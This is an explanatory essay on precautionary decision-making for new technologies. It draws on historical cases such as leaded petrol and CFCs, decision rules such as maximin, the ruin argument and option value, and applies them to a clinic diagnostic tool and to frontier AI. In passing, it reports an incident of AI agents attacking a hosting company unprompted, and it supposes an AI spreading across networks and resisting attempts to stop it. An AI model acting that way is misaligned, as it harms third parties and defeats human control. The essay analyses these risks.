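Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923 because the added lead made engines run more smoothly. Lead was already a well-known poison, and public health experts objected almost at once. In 1924 several workers died after making the additive at a refinery in New Jersey. The manufacturer suspended sales, and the government held a conference on the danger in 1925, but sales resumed the following year. The United States began to reduce the lead in petrol only in the 1970s. By then an industry had depended on leaded petrol for decades, which made it much harder to remove. The United States banned it for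 road vehicles in 1996, and in 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling it for cars.

When CFCs were introduced around 1930, they seemed safer than the gases then used in refrigerators, such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a family if they leaked. CFCs were neither poisonous nor flammable. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland first publicly warned that CFCs might destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and in 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production.

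Restricting a technology can have good indirect effects too, as it did with CFCs. Slides from CHE (2013), a health and environment network, cite a United Nations projection that action on CFCs from 1987 prevents 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cases of cataracts. CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, so cutting them helped the climate as well. The slides put this benefit at the equivalent of 215 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over two decades, worth €2,150 billion if each tonne does €10 of damage.

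### How much was really unknown?

In several of these histories, someone had foreseen the danger or could easily have done so, although people often cite them as warnings about unforeseen consequences.

| Decision | Indirect effect that mattered most | What people knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping Japan's reactors shut | Deaths in cold weather | Expensive electricity makes heating harder to afford, but nobody knew how many would die |
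| Closing Germany's reactors | Deaths from air pollution | Scientists already knew that pollution from coal kills people |
| Tightening American drug law in 1962 | Useful drugs that never reached patients | Extra tests obviously cost time and money, but nobody could name the drugs that would be lost |
| Selling thalidomide | Malformed babies | Unknown at first, and companies did not routinely test for it |
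| Selling leaded petrol | Lead poisoning among the public | Lead was a known poison, but experts disagreed about small doses |
| Selling CFCs | Damage to the ozone layer | Unknown until 1974, then disputed |

CFCs are the clearest example of unawareness. A regulator in 1930 could not have asked for a test of their effect on the ozone layer, because nobody had thought they might have one. A rule strict enough to block CFCs merely because they might have unknown effects would also have blocked other new refrigerants, leaving families with gases known to be poisonous. After 1974 people could investigate a specific danger, and action was delayed while they argued over the evidence and agreed on what to do.

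Thalidomide shows that ordinary caution can guard against some unknown effects. People could have seen that a drug for pregnant women needed better testing without predicting the malformations. Trying to imagine more possible effects would hardly have helped with leaded petrol, because critics had already named the danger in the 1920s and the companies went ahead anyway.

### Counting mistakes

If governments reacted to false alarms more often than they ignored true ones, that would be a reason to be less cautious. The European Environment Agency's first volume of *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) presented 14 case studies of hazards and concluded that governments had often ignored clear evidence. It included little about false alarms, so the agency commissioned a chapter on them for the second volume (2013).

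Hansen and Tickner (2013), in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, examined 88 cases that others had called false alarms. They counted a case as a false alarm if a government had regulated as a precaution and the regulation had turned out to be unnecessary. Only four cases qualified: a 1976 swine flu scare in the United States, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, and the maize disease southern corn leaf blight. In the others, the risk was real or still in dispute, no regulation had followed, or the government had been trading one risk against another.

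This is good evidence that people call too many warnings false alarms. But we can't use it to estimate how often regulators overreact, because the 88 cases were not a random sample of regulations. The definition also leaves out a common mistake, which is responding to a real danger in a way that does more harm than good. Germany's nuclear closures would not count as a false alarm, because reactors can have accidents, and neither would the 1962 drug law, because some drugs don't work. Disputed cases add to the uncertainty, because some of those warnings may turn out to be false.

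Collections of ignored warnings have the opposite problem. Suppose one country ignores 1,000 warnings and 14 of them prove right, while another ignores 20 and 14 prove right. A book about the 14 disasters would be just as alarming in either country, yet a new warning would have a 1.4% chance of being right in the first and a 70% chance in the second. We would need to know about all the warnings that came to nothing to tell the two cases apart, and hardly anyone writes books about those. *Late lessons from early warnings* includes some warnings that were still unresolved when it came out, such as those about mobile phones and nanotechnology, but an account of every warning would be much longer.

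Successful precautions are also easy to miss. If governments had banned CFCs in 1975, there might never have been a hole in the ozone layer, and many people would now think Molina and Rowland had exaggerated. The parents of thalidomide's victims could say which drug was responsible, but nobody can identify the patients who died in 1968 because a company decided in 1964 not to develop a drug. We are therefore likely to undercount both the disasters that caution prevented and the deaths it caused.

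Even a perfect count of mistakes would give one over saccharin the same weight as one over leaded petrol, although a few very large mistakes could matter more than hundreds of small ones.

### What carries over to AI

The nuclear closures are most like a decision to withdraw an AI tool that already works. Suppose the health ministry in the clinic example suspends the diagnostic tool over safety concerns. If clinicians turn to an ordinary chatbot on their phones instead, patients may get worse advice than before, much as Germans breathed more coal smoke after the reactors closed. To find out, the ministry should ask clinicians what they would do before it decides.

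Declining to fund a new tool is more like the drug lag, because the patients who would have benefited will never know what they missed and nobody will complain on their behalf. A funder can correct for this by writing down the expected benefit beforehand and counting its loss against saying no. Leaded petrol suggests a different precaution, which is to look for warnings that people have already made and check whether those dismissing them have money at stake. This takes less work than trying to imagine every possible harm, and it would have been enough in several of these cases.

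The comparison is weaker for frontier AI. Lead was as poisonous in 1973 as in 1923, so evidence about it accumulated for fifty years. Companies replace AI models within months, and a study of one may not apply to the next. But they can also correct some software faults within days, whereas the ozone layer takes decades to recover. A frontier model has many more uses than a sedative or a refrigerant, so it is harder to know what to test. None of these studies measures whether a useful product might attract investment to a dangerous one, which is the effect that would worry the funder most.

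In all these cases, people could also still change course after the damage became clear. Grünenthal withdrew thalidomide, and governments phased out CFCs. If a technology had killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it, so the absence of such cases doesn't show that the risk is small. Past technologies are therefore a poor guide to how likely advanced AI is to do harm that nobody could stop or repair.

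## What does precaution require when the worst outcome is a catastrophe?

If a harm would be irreparable, waiting for proof of it may mean acting too late. The **precautionary principle** is a family of rules that permit or require protective measures before there is proof of harm. Governments and campaigners developed these rules mainly for pollution and other environmental dangers. People usually cite two versions.

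Governments agreed on one version of the precautionary principle at a United Nations conference in 1992. Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* says that when there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", governments may not put off cost-effective measures to protect the environment just because they lack "full scientific certainty". This rules out one excuse for inaction but doesn't require any particular measure. A government that thought every available measure too expensive could comply without doing anything.

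The other version came out of the 1998 Wingspread meeting of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists. The *Wingspread Statement*, published by the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), calls for precautions against any activity that threatens health or the environment, "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". It also puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity, not on the public. It doesn't require the harm to be serious or irreversible, or the precautions to be cost-effective.

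According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, shifting the burden of proof means that people who want to go ahead with something must produce enough evidence that it is safe, whereas normally those who want to ban it must show enough evidence of danger. Critics sometimes take the shift to mean that a company must prove its product safe with absolute certainty, which nobody could do, but the actual demand is more modest. Where the burden falls also affects how much anyone learns, because a company that can sell its product until somebody proves it harmful has a reason not to look for harm.

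Under the Rio version, uncertainty about antibiotic resistance would not excuse failing to count prescriptions in the clinics, since counting them is cheap. Under the Wingspread version, the foundation would have to show that its tool won't speed up resistance or draw investment into frontier AI. It could gather evidence about prescriptions within months, but it is hard to imagine what evidence about investment would satisfy a sceptic.

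### A rule that forbids every option

Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, accepts the Rio version, since people also guard against uncertain harms when they buy smoke alarms. He objects to the strong version, which requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argues that this rule gives no guidance because it forbids every option, including doing nothing.

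One of Sunstein's examples is a proposal to lower the American limit on arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. In the worst case, more than 100 people a year would die under the old limit, so precaution seems to favour the new one. But the new limit would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives. People who pay more for water have less to spend on staying healthy. By one estimate, every $7 million that regulation costs leads to one death, so the new limit could cause almost 30 deaths a year. Other estimates are $15 million and $50 million per death, and Sunstein doesn't endorse any of the three. Higher bills might also lead people to use private wells, which can contain even more arsenic. Both limits carry a possible risk to health, so the strong precautionary principle forbids both.

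Doing nothing also has unknown effects (the inaction argument), and Sunstein argues that a precautionary rule that ignores them contradicts itself. He thinks people overlook the contradiction because they consider one danger at a time. Precaution seems to require closing nuclear plants if they consider only reactor accidents, and keeping them open if they consider only coal smoke.

Defenders reply that hardly anyone holds the version he attacks. The Encyclopedia cites Alan Randall, who points out that the objection assumes both that any risk, however small, triggers the principle and that the risks of regulating and not regulating are usually about equal. But most versions apply only to severe dangers, and the dangers of one choice are often much worse than those of the other. This is a fair defense of the Rio version, but it is less convincing for Wingspread, which sets no minimum level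 of harm.

### Consistency and efficiency

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Steel tries to find a version between the weak and strong ones. He describes the critics' case as a dilemma in which the weak version is trivial and the strong one is incoherent. He starts from the idea that uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction in the face of serious threats. He denies that this is trivial, because it rules out any decision method that can't produce an answer until the science is settled. For example, a ministry that insisted on a full cost-benefit analysis before acting on a suspected poison would violate the principle if nobody could supply the probabilities.

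To apply the principle, a regulator has to specify how bad the harm must be, how much evidence there must be for it, and what precaution to take. Steel adds a proportionality requirement with two parts. Consistency means that the version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the least costly precaution that passes this test. He notes that demanding more evidence of harm would not answer Sunstein's objection, because there may be just as much evidence that the precaution is harmful.

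Suppose a health ministry adopts the rule "If there is some evidence that an action could cost 100 lives, don't take it." It can't use this rule to block the clinics, because blocking them would cost 100 lives. If it raises the threshold to 10,000 lives, the loss of the 100 patients no longer rules out blocking the clinics. The ministry can then block them if there is some evidence that they would contribute to a harm that large. But if there is also some evidence that blocking them would make such a harm more likely, perhaps by letting an epidemic spread unnoticed, the rule also forbids blocking them.

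Steel's principle therefore can't justify refusing the clinics when there is evidence of comparable dangers on both sides, but it can still justify smaller precautions. For example, if a second check on antibiotic prescriptions would limit resistance as effectively as banning the tool, efficiency favours the check.

These requirements rule out many bad arguments for precaution, but the ministry still has to choose the threshold, and the answer changed when the threshold rose from 100 lives to 10,000. Steel recommends first choosing a safety target, which is a value judgement, and then asking for as little evidence as consistency allows.

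Some defenders try to avoid the dilemma by distinguishing between doing and allowing harm. Steel answers that a regulation is itself an action, so the government causes any deaths that result from it. On his view, the distinction does not favour banning a tool over permitting it.

### Planning for the worst case

Another approach to precaution uses **maximin**, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin needs no probabilities, which helps when nobody knows them, but it can also ignore probabilities that people know. The Encyclopedia compares an option worth 7 in one scenario and 6 in another with an option worth 15 in the first scenario and 5 in the second. Maximin selects the first option because 6 is more than 5, even if there is a 99% chance of the scenario where the second option would yield 15 instead of 7.

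If the clinics could save 300 lives or lose 200, maximin favours doing nothing, which has a net value of zero. Some philosophers prefer **minimax regret**, the rule of choosing the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest. Funding the clinics could turn out 200 lives worse than declining, while declining could turn out 300 lives worse than funding, so minimax regret favours funding. Steel observes that a precautionary principle cannot be identical to both rules, because they contradict each other.

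Maximin also gives a different answer if we apply it to final outcomes instead of expected numbers. Suppose the 100 lives saved are certain, and the large harm could occur with or without the programme. If it occurs, 10,000 people die in either case, but the programme has saved 100 others. The worst outcome is therefore better with the programme, so maximin would recommend funding the clinics even if they raised the chance of the harm from 1% to 99%. It favours refusal only if refusing guarantees that the harm won't happen.

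In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed limiting maximin to decisions that meet four conditions, which he adapted from John Rawls. The Encyclopedia sets them out roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can say how likely the outcomes are, or any estimate is extremely insecure.
2. The decision-makers care relatively little about what they could gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
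3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes, while the guaranteed minimum is acceptable.
4. The outcomes are realistic.

Buying insurance is his everyday example. A family pays a premium that it will hardly miss to avoid a loss it could not bear.

He believes climate change may also meet the conditions. In an earlier article, Gardiner (2004) quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who considered what would happen if cutting emissions permanently cost the United States 2% of its income. Americans' income would then have doubled by 2062 instead of 2060, which is a small loss if the alternative might be disastrous.

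Gardiner also gives a reason to distrust cost-benefit analysis over long periods. Economists usually value future money less than money today. At a discount rate of 5% a year, losing all the real estate in Denmark 500 years from now, then worth about $238 billion, would count as losing $6 today.

### The clinics and frontier AI

In September 2026, leading figures in the AI industry called for slower progress. That month, the Irish Times column *‘I told you so’ will be too late* supported them on precautionary grounds, arguing that slowing down is rational when risks are unknown, perhaps huge, and hard to contain. The columnist concedes that the fears may prove grossly exaggerated, but argues that if they are right, nobody will be able to take precautions afterwards. Gardiner reasons similarly, and his conditions help show what else must be true for the argument to hold.

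For both the clinics and frontier AI, the probabilities of the worst outcomes are unreliable. Researchers have measured how often the diagnostic tool gives unsafe advice, but not whether clinics speed up frontier AI. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tested a method for checking whether decision-makers understand a system well enough. One test case was the argument in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They found that people can rely on direct measurements of a system when uncertainty is low, but may have only structural and theoretical arguments when it is very high. Such an argument can be a good reason for concern without providing a reliable probability.

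Whether the outcomes are realistic is more debatable. The column cites an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. This makes it credible that AI systems could do damage their makers didn't intend, but it is weak evidence that they could kill everyone. The columnist thinks it would be bad enough if rogue agents took over large parts of the internet, so the argument doesn't rely on extinction. For the fear about the clinics to come true, a successful programme would also have to lead to more investment, and that investment would have to lead to a disaster that would not otherwise have happened. Each step is possible, but a single programme would probably make little difference.

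The clinics clearly fail the condition about gains. The foundation would give up 100 lives, and nobody could say that the patients care relatively little about surviving. Whether frontier AI meets the condition depends on what a slowdown would delay. If it mainly delayed better chatbots and higher profits, the condition would hold. If it delayed cures, people who would have lived long enough to receive them might care a great deal. One could still defend precaution by claiming that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could make up for the risk of them. That claim is more plausible for human extinction than for the large harm in the clinic example, where lives are at stake on both sides and we can compare 100 with 10,000.

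Refusing the clinics also guarantees very little, because the 100 patients die and the large harm may happen anyway. A single AI company that slows down similarly guarantees little, because its competitors can continue. An agreement among all the leading companies and governments would come much closer to guaranteeing a minimum, if they could verify that everyone was complying. The columnist expects competition between companies and between countries to prevent such an agreement. So Gardiner's conditions support a coordinated slowdown better than a unilateral one, and they don't support refusing the clinics.

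Steel summarises the conditions more strictly than the Encyclopedia does. On his reading, the precaution must be certain to prevent the catastrophe and must require very little sacrifice. Such a precaution would be justified under nearly any decision rule, so he thinks Gardiner's rule is little help with harder choices. Slowing frontier AI is one of those choices, since it may require a large sacrifice and may fail. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that a varied set of practices from navigation fits our intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's single rule.

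A less extreme rule would give bad outcomes extra weight without ignoring everything else. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes two reasons for doing this and argues that the second is a better basis for precaution. The first is dislike of unknown probabilities, and the second is the view that worse scenarios deserve more attention even when the probabilities are known. Suppose a funder counts each death from the large harm twice. The net value of the clinics becomes 100 − 20,000 × *d*, and the programme is worthwhile only if *d* is below 0.5 percentage points instead of 1. The funder still needs an estimate of *d* to apply this rule.

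### The argument from ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) defend precaution in a different way. They are concerned with **ruin**, a loss from which nobody can recover. Suppose a gambler stakes all their money on every round, with a 60% chance of doubling it and a 40% chance of losing it and having to leave the game. Each round multiplies their expected wealth by 1.2, so after ten rounds it is about six times what they started with. But their chance of having any money left is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%.

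Small risks of ruin also add up when people take them repeatedly. If an activity has a 1% chance of causing ruin each time, the chance of ruin after 100 times is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

| Risk of ruin each time | After 100 times | After 1,000 times | After 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |

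Taleb and colleagues conclude that we should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable, because if taking such a risk once seems reasonable, taking another will seem just as reasonable. This warning is useful to funders, who usually consider one project at a time. If 100 funders each support a project with an independent 0.1% chance of causing human extinction, the combined chance is about 9.5%, although each funder may think their own project's risk is too small to matter.

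However, ruin becomes almost certain only if the risk doesn't shrink quickly enough. If the risk is 1% the first time and halves each time after, the total risk never reaches 2%. Developers of frontier AI might learn to make each model safer than the last, or each model might be more capable and more dangerous. The calculation doesn't show which is more likely.

Taleb and colleagues restrict their principle to irreversible harm that could spread through a whole system. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough for small amounts of nuclear power, because its risks are well studied and mostly local. They want severe limits on genetically modified crops, which can breed with wild plants and spread beyond anyone's control. The principle's recommendations therefore depend heavily on what counts as a genuine risk of ruin. Sunstein points out that many people expect such crops to provide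 cheaper and healthier food in poor countries, so restricting them could also lead to deaths.

By the same criteria, a wrong diagnosis in one clinic is a local harm. If every clinic used the same model, they could all make the same mistake at once. That could be a disaster, but the health ministry could withdraw the tool and the country would recover. A frontier AI system that spread across computer networks and resisted attempts to stop it would be closer to the kind of catastrophe Taleb and colleagues describe.

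Taleb and colleagues also claim that the harm from ruin is infinite, so even a tiny chance of it outweighs any benefit. But if doing nothing also has some chance of leading to ruin, its expected harm is infinite too, and the calculation gives no reason to prefer a 1% chance of ruin to a 99% chance. They reply that natural risks are practically zero, since life on Earth has survived more than three billion years of them. However, people have lived with nuclear weapons for less than a century, so we can infer little about the risk of nuclear war from that record.

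The baseline may therefore carry its own risk of ruin. To take invented numbers, suppose that without advanced AI, war and disease have a 0.1% chance each year of destroying civilisation. Suppose also that building advanced AI has a one-off 5% chance of destroying it, but afterwards cuts the yearly risk to 0.02%.

| Period | Chance of ruin without advanced AI | Chance of ruin with advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
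| 20 years | 2.0% | 5.4% |
| 100 years | 9.5% | 6.9% |

Building AI is more dangerous than not building it over 20 years, but safer over 100. If AI increased the risk of war instead, building it would be more dangerous over any period. The argument from ruin is a strong reason to keep the total risk low, but it supports slowing AI down only if doing so lowers the total risk.

### Who has to prove what?

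Max More, a philosopher who favours using technology to enhance human abilities, proposed the **proactionary principle** as an alternative to precaution. In *The Proactionary Principle*, he argues that the freedom to innovate is valuable to humanity, so the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict it. He also argues that restrictions should be proportionate to the probability and size of the harm. The Extropy Institute's version, also titled *The Proactionary Principle*, says that decision-makers should also count the opportunities a restriction would sacrifice and rely on science rather than popular perception.

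Counting lost opportunities is sensible because it would make a regulator less likely to overlook the patients harmed by a drug lag. But More's rule about the burden of proof has the same weakness as Wingspread's. When *d* could be either positive or negative, nobody can prove that the clinics are safe or that they are dangerous. Wingspread then requires the foundation to hold back and More's principle allows it to go ahead, entirely because they place the burden of proof on different sides and not because of any evidence about the clinics.

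There may still be good reasons to put the burden on one side. *Knowing and acting* (Holbrook and Briggle, 2013) observes that how much people want to know before acting likely depends on what they stand to gain or lose. Fossil fuel companies profit from an early start and don't bear the full cost of pollution, while people worried about their water would rather wait. AI companies are in a similar position, since they would receive much of the profit from a new frontier model while everyone shared the danger. In the clinics, however, the patients who might receive bad advice are also the people the tool is meant to help.

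It also matters whether anyone could correct a mistake. If the clinics' tool turns out to be harmful, the foundation can withdraw it, so it seems reasonable for the foundation and its opponents to share the burden of proof. Opponents should offer some evidence of a specific and serious harm, and the foundation should collect the information needed to check it. For a risk of ruin, More's rule could fail badly, because conclusive evidence of the danger might come only with the disaster. There is a better case for making developers of frontier AI show that their systems are safe before they go ahead, as long as regulators also consider the dangers people would face during the delay.

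## When is it worth waiting to learn more?

A funder who can't tell whether the clinics would do more good than harm might put off the decision for a year. Patients would go undiagnosed in the meantime, so the delay is worthwhile only if it brings information that could change the decision.

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained why it can be worth waiting to learn more before making an irreversible decision. Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year. Suppose an authority wants to flood a valley for a reservoir. If it floods the valley now and later learns that a plant there could have cured a disease, the plant is gone. If it waits, it can still build the reservoir next year. By flooding the valley now, the authority therefore also loses the chance to use what people learn later. **Option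 value** is what a decision-maker gains by keeping a choice open until they know more.

According to the OECD, waiting has this kind of value only when there is uncertainty, an irreversible step and an opportunity to learn. A funder who is uncertain but can't learn more gains nothing by waiting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) stress in *Quasi-Option Value* that irreversibility makes acting now less attractive, but that acting now may still be best.

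### What a year's delay is worth

Suppose the funder thinks *d*, the programme's effect on the probability of the large harm, is equally likely to be a rise of 3 percentage points or a fall of 2. Suppose also that waiting a year would reduce the number of lives the programme saves directly from 100 to 90.

| | Lives saved if *d* is −2 | Lives saved if *d* is +3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund the clinics now | 300 | −200 | 50 |
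| Wait, learn nothing, then fund them | 290 | −210 | 40 |
| Wait, learn *d*, then fund them only if it is −2 | 290 | 0 | 145 |

If the year reveals *d*, waiting is worth 145 lives, because the funder can decline in the bad case. If it reveals nothing, the funder will fund the clinics anyway, and waiting is worth only 40 lives, 10 fewer than acting at once. Fisher and Hanemann call the difference between waiting with and without information the quasi-option value, which here is 145 − 40 = 105 lives. A funder who overlooked the coming information would compare 40 with 50 and fund the clinics too soon.

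Real studies rarely settle a question completely. Suppose instead that the year produces a test that is right with probability *a*, whichever value *d* has, and that the funder acts on the result.

1. There is a 50% chance that *d* is −2. The test then recommends funding with probability *a*, which saves 290 lives. Otherwise the funder wrongly declines and saves none.
2. There is a 50% chance that *d* is +3. The test then wrongly recommends funding with probability 1 − *a*, which costs 210 lives.
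3. The value of waiting is 0.5 × *a* × 290 − 0.5 × (1 − *a*) × 210, which simplifies to 250 × *a* − 105.
4. This is more than the 50 lives from acting now if *a* is above 155 ÷ 250, or 62%.

So the test doesn't have to be much better than a coin toss to justify the delay. But if the test is right less than 58% of the time, the funder should ignore it and fund the clinics, because following it would save fewer than 40 lives.

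A small chance of a complete answer can also justify waiting. If there is a 10% chance that the year reveals *d* and a 90% chance that it reveals nothing, waiting is worth 0.1 × 145 + 0.9 × 40 = 50.5 lives. But this reasoning can keep a funder waiting too long, because a funder who learns nothing in the first year can make the same argument in the second, and each year of waiting means another 10 lives lost. After a year with no answer, the funder should at least start to doubt the 10% estimate.

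Waiting can also do irreversible damage. The table counts the patients who die during the year, but not the risk that the foundation might lose the opportunity altogether, for instance if the government signs a contract with another supplier. The Gates Foundation is hurrying for a similar reason. In the example, waiting for a conclusive answer is still better than acting now unless the chance of losing the opportunity is above about 66%.

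The result depends most on how much of the harm is permanent. Suppose the foundation will learn *d* within a year whether or not it acts, and could then completely undo the programme's effect on the large harm by cancelling it. Acting now is worth 0.5 × 300 + 0.5 × 10 = 155 lives, which is better than waiting. Even in the bad case, the clinics save 10 people before they lose their funding. But if just 7% of the added risk remained after cancellation, waiting would be better again. Any effect on investment in frontier AI would probably outlast the programme.

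### The case for slow adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply similar reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, every sector starts with an old, safe technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster, but nobody knows at first whether it will. If it does, some sectors can go back to the old technology and others are stuck with the new one. Schools, for example, might be unable to give up language models even after learning that they harm students. A disaster does more damage if the technology has become more capable.

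In this model, the longer we go without a disaster, the less likely it is that the technology will cause one. Acemoglu and Lensman give an example in which the technology has a 20% chance of causing a disaster and, if it does, the disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without one, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence) lowers the chance to about 8%. After 40 years, it is about 3%.

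A sector should switch to the new technology once this condition holds:

extra output now > chance that the disaster strikes now × chance of being stuck × lasting loss if stuck

The extra output grows as the technology improves, while the chance of disaster shrinks as time passes without one. Sectors where a disaster would do the least damage should therefore adopt the technology first. This holds even without any special dislike of risk, as long as some sectors can't go back after adopting it.

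In the example, half the sectors would be stuck, and the damage in each would be between one and five times its output. If the new technology raises growth from 2% a year to 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years. The formula implies that no sector should switch for roughly the first 18 years, partly because the two technologies start out equally good, so early adopters gain little.

If the new technology instead raises growth to 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Adoption should be slower because a technology that improves faster also does more damage if it goes wrong. Its greatest benefits also lie further in the future, so a short delay gives up relatively little of their value. This result holds only in sectors where the damage would exceed what the technology produces. If the damage would be smaller, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

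These figures are not reliable as forecasts. If the starting chance of disaster is 2% instead of 20%, the same formula gives full adoption in about 14 years, and Acemoglu and Lensman admit huge uncertainty about the right numbers. The model also treats damage as lost output, so it can't be used to decide when to launch a superintelligence that might kill everybody.

Left to themselves, companies in the model adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also adopt in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman's example is disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. A tax on every use of the technology would slow all sectors, but the companies with the least to lose would still adopt first. A separate tax for each sector could fix the order, but setting these taxes requires detailed information about the harm in each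 one.

They therefore suggest a "regulatory sandbox". The government bars the technology from the sectors with the most potential for harm until a disaster seems sufficiently unlikely, and lets other sectors decide whether to adopt it. The government needs to know only roughly which sectors are most dangerous.

Under such a rule, clinics without doctors could probably use a diagnostic tool early, because most of its mistakes would be local and the health ministry could withdraw it. But in the model, the new technology improves at the same rate however many sectors use it, so the model leaves out the worry that the tool's success in clinics might speed up frontier AI.

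### Harms that appear only in use

Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn about the danger over time, even if nobody uses the technology. They defend this as a simplification, since people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) instead assumes that people discover harm only through use. Wider use makes them more likely to notice it, and they learn nothing about it during a pause.

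In an invented example, a health ministry can use a tool in none, half or all of the country for a year, and then decides again for a second year. Using the tool everywhere prevents 100 deaths a year if it is safe and causes 200 extra deaths a year if it isn't. The ministry thinks there is a 35% chance that the tool is unsafe. On average, using it everywhere would therefore lead to 5 more deaths a year than not using it, so a ministry that ignored the value of learning would never start.

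Following Gans, suppose that if the tool is harmful, the chance of noticing the harm in the first year equals the share of the country that uses the tool. If the ministry tries the tool and notices no harm, it uses the tool everywhere in the second year. The last row of the table adds a laboratory with an 80% chance of finding the harm before anyone uses the tool.

| First year | Lives saved over two years if the ministry can withdraw the tool | Lives saved over two years if it can't |
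|---|---|---|
| No use and no testing | 0 | 0 |
| Use in half the country | 27.5 | 10 |
| Use everywhere | 60 | −10 |
| No use, but laboratory tests | 51 | 51 |

If the ministry can withdraw the tool, it should use the tool everywhere at once, even though it expects to lose lives in the first year. If it can't, using the tool everywhere is the worst choice, and using it in half the country is better than not using it at all. The laboratory changes the best choice again, because a ministry that could never withdraw the tool can learn about it there without the risk of using it on the country.

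Gans disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman largely about what people can learn about a technology without using it. He accepts that testing beforehand works well for drugs and buildings, but thinks it works less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A new social media algorithm could look harmless in a short test and still change people's behaviour once it is in general use. Misinformation and job losses are also hard to assess before deployment, according to Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*.

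Fisher and Hanemann make the opposite judgement about the environment. They think separate research resolves uncertainty about environmental costs more often than development does. An oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil, but biologists can study a forest's plants without anyone cutting the forest down. Fisher and Hanemann add that even where development is the only way to learn, a small amount of it may be enough.

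Gans comes close to this view in a newspaper article, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), where he recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause. In his formal model, a small experiment is unlikely to reveal the harm, so the advice works best where people can learn a lot from a little use, as with the tool's effect on antibiotic prescriptions.

### Early ignorance, late control

The results of an experiment can also come too late. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the **Collingridge dilemma**. While a technology is new, people can still change it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know, changing it has become slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that change becomes harder because people and institutions adjust to a technology as it spreads, and some acquire an interest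 in keeping it.

The dilemma is common, but neither half of it always holds. Critics recognised the danger of leaded petrol early, and governments managed to phase out CFCs late.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that a new technology is easier to control when it does harm in a familiar way. A new kind of engine still burns fuel, so regulators can predict much of its pollution before anyone sells it. Regulators have more trouble with technologies that spread everywhere and are hard to define, and with harms that depend on how society reacts. The antibiotic problem is familiar, since doctors have overprescribed for decades without AI. Frontier AI, however, has most of the features that make control difficult.

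Collingridge also proposed remedies, though Genus and Stirling think in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that his readers have neglected them. They include keeping several technologies available, choosing ones that still work tolerably when people make mistakes, and preferring many small units to a few very large ones. For example, the clinics could keep their simpler rule-based system running alongside the AI tool so that staff could go back to it. Running both takes money and training time, so it would be tempting to drop the older system once the AI tool seems to work. Gans similarly proposes that governments fund AI designs that the market neglects, so that regulators have an alternative if the dominant design turns out to be harmful.

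### Pilots, staged release and stopping conditions

A funder can fund only part of the programme. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, notes that some standard conclusions about option value change when partial development is possible.

Suppose the foundation spends the first year on a pilot in a tenth of the clinics. The pilot has a tenth of the programme's effects, good and bad, and its effect on the large harm is permanent. If the foundation learns from the pilot that *d* is −2, it expands the programme and saves a total of 291 lives. If it learns that *d* is +3, it stops, but the pilot has already saved one life directly and raised the risk by the equivalent of 30 deaths. The average is 131 lives saved, compared with 50 if the foundation acts now and 145 if it waits and learns *d* without a pilot. But if the foundation would expand the programme whatever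 the result, the average falls to 41, and funding the full programme from the start would be better.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models companies deciding whether to adopt AI, similarly treats a pilot as valuable only because it improves a later decision. It cites earlier work on what makes a pilot a real option, including a limit on possible losses and a credible right to choose later. A foundation doesn't have that right if it has already promised the government a national programme.

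| | What it can reveal | What the foundation can reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot in a few clinics | Common errors, changes in prescribing, early effects on staff | Nearly everything that happens inside the clinics |
| Staged release, one region at a time | Rarer errors, and how staff, patients and other suppliers respond | Less at each stage, as clinics come to depend on the tool |
| Stopping conditions agreed in advance | Nothing by themselves, but they settle what staff must measure | The same things as before, but probably sooner |

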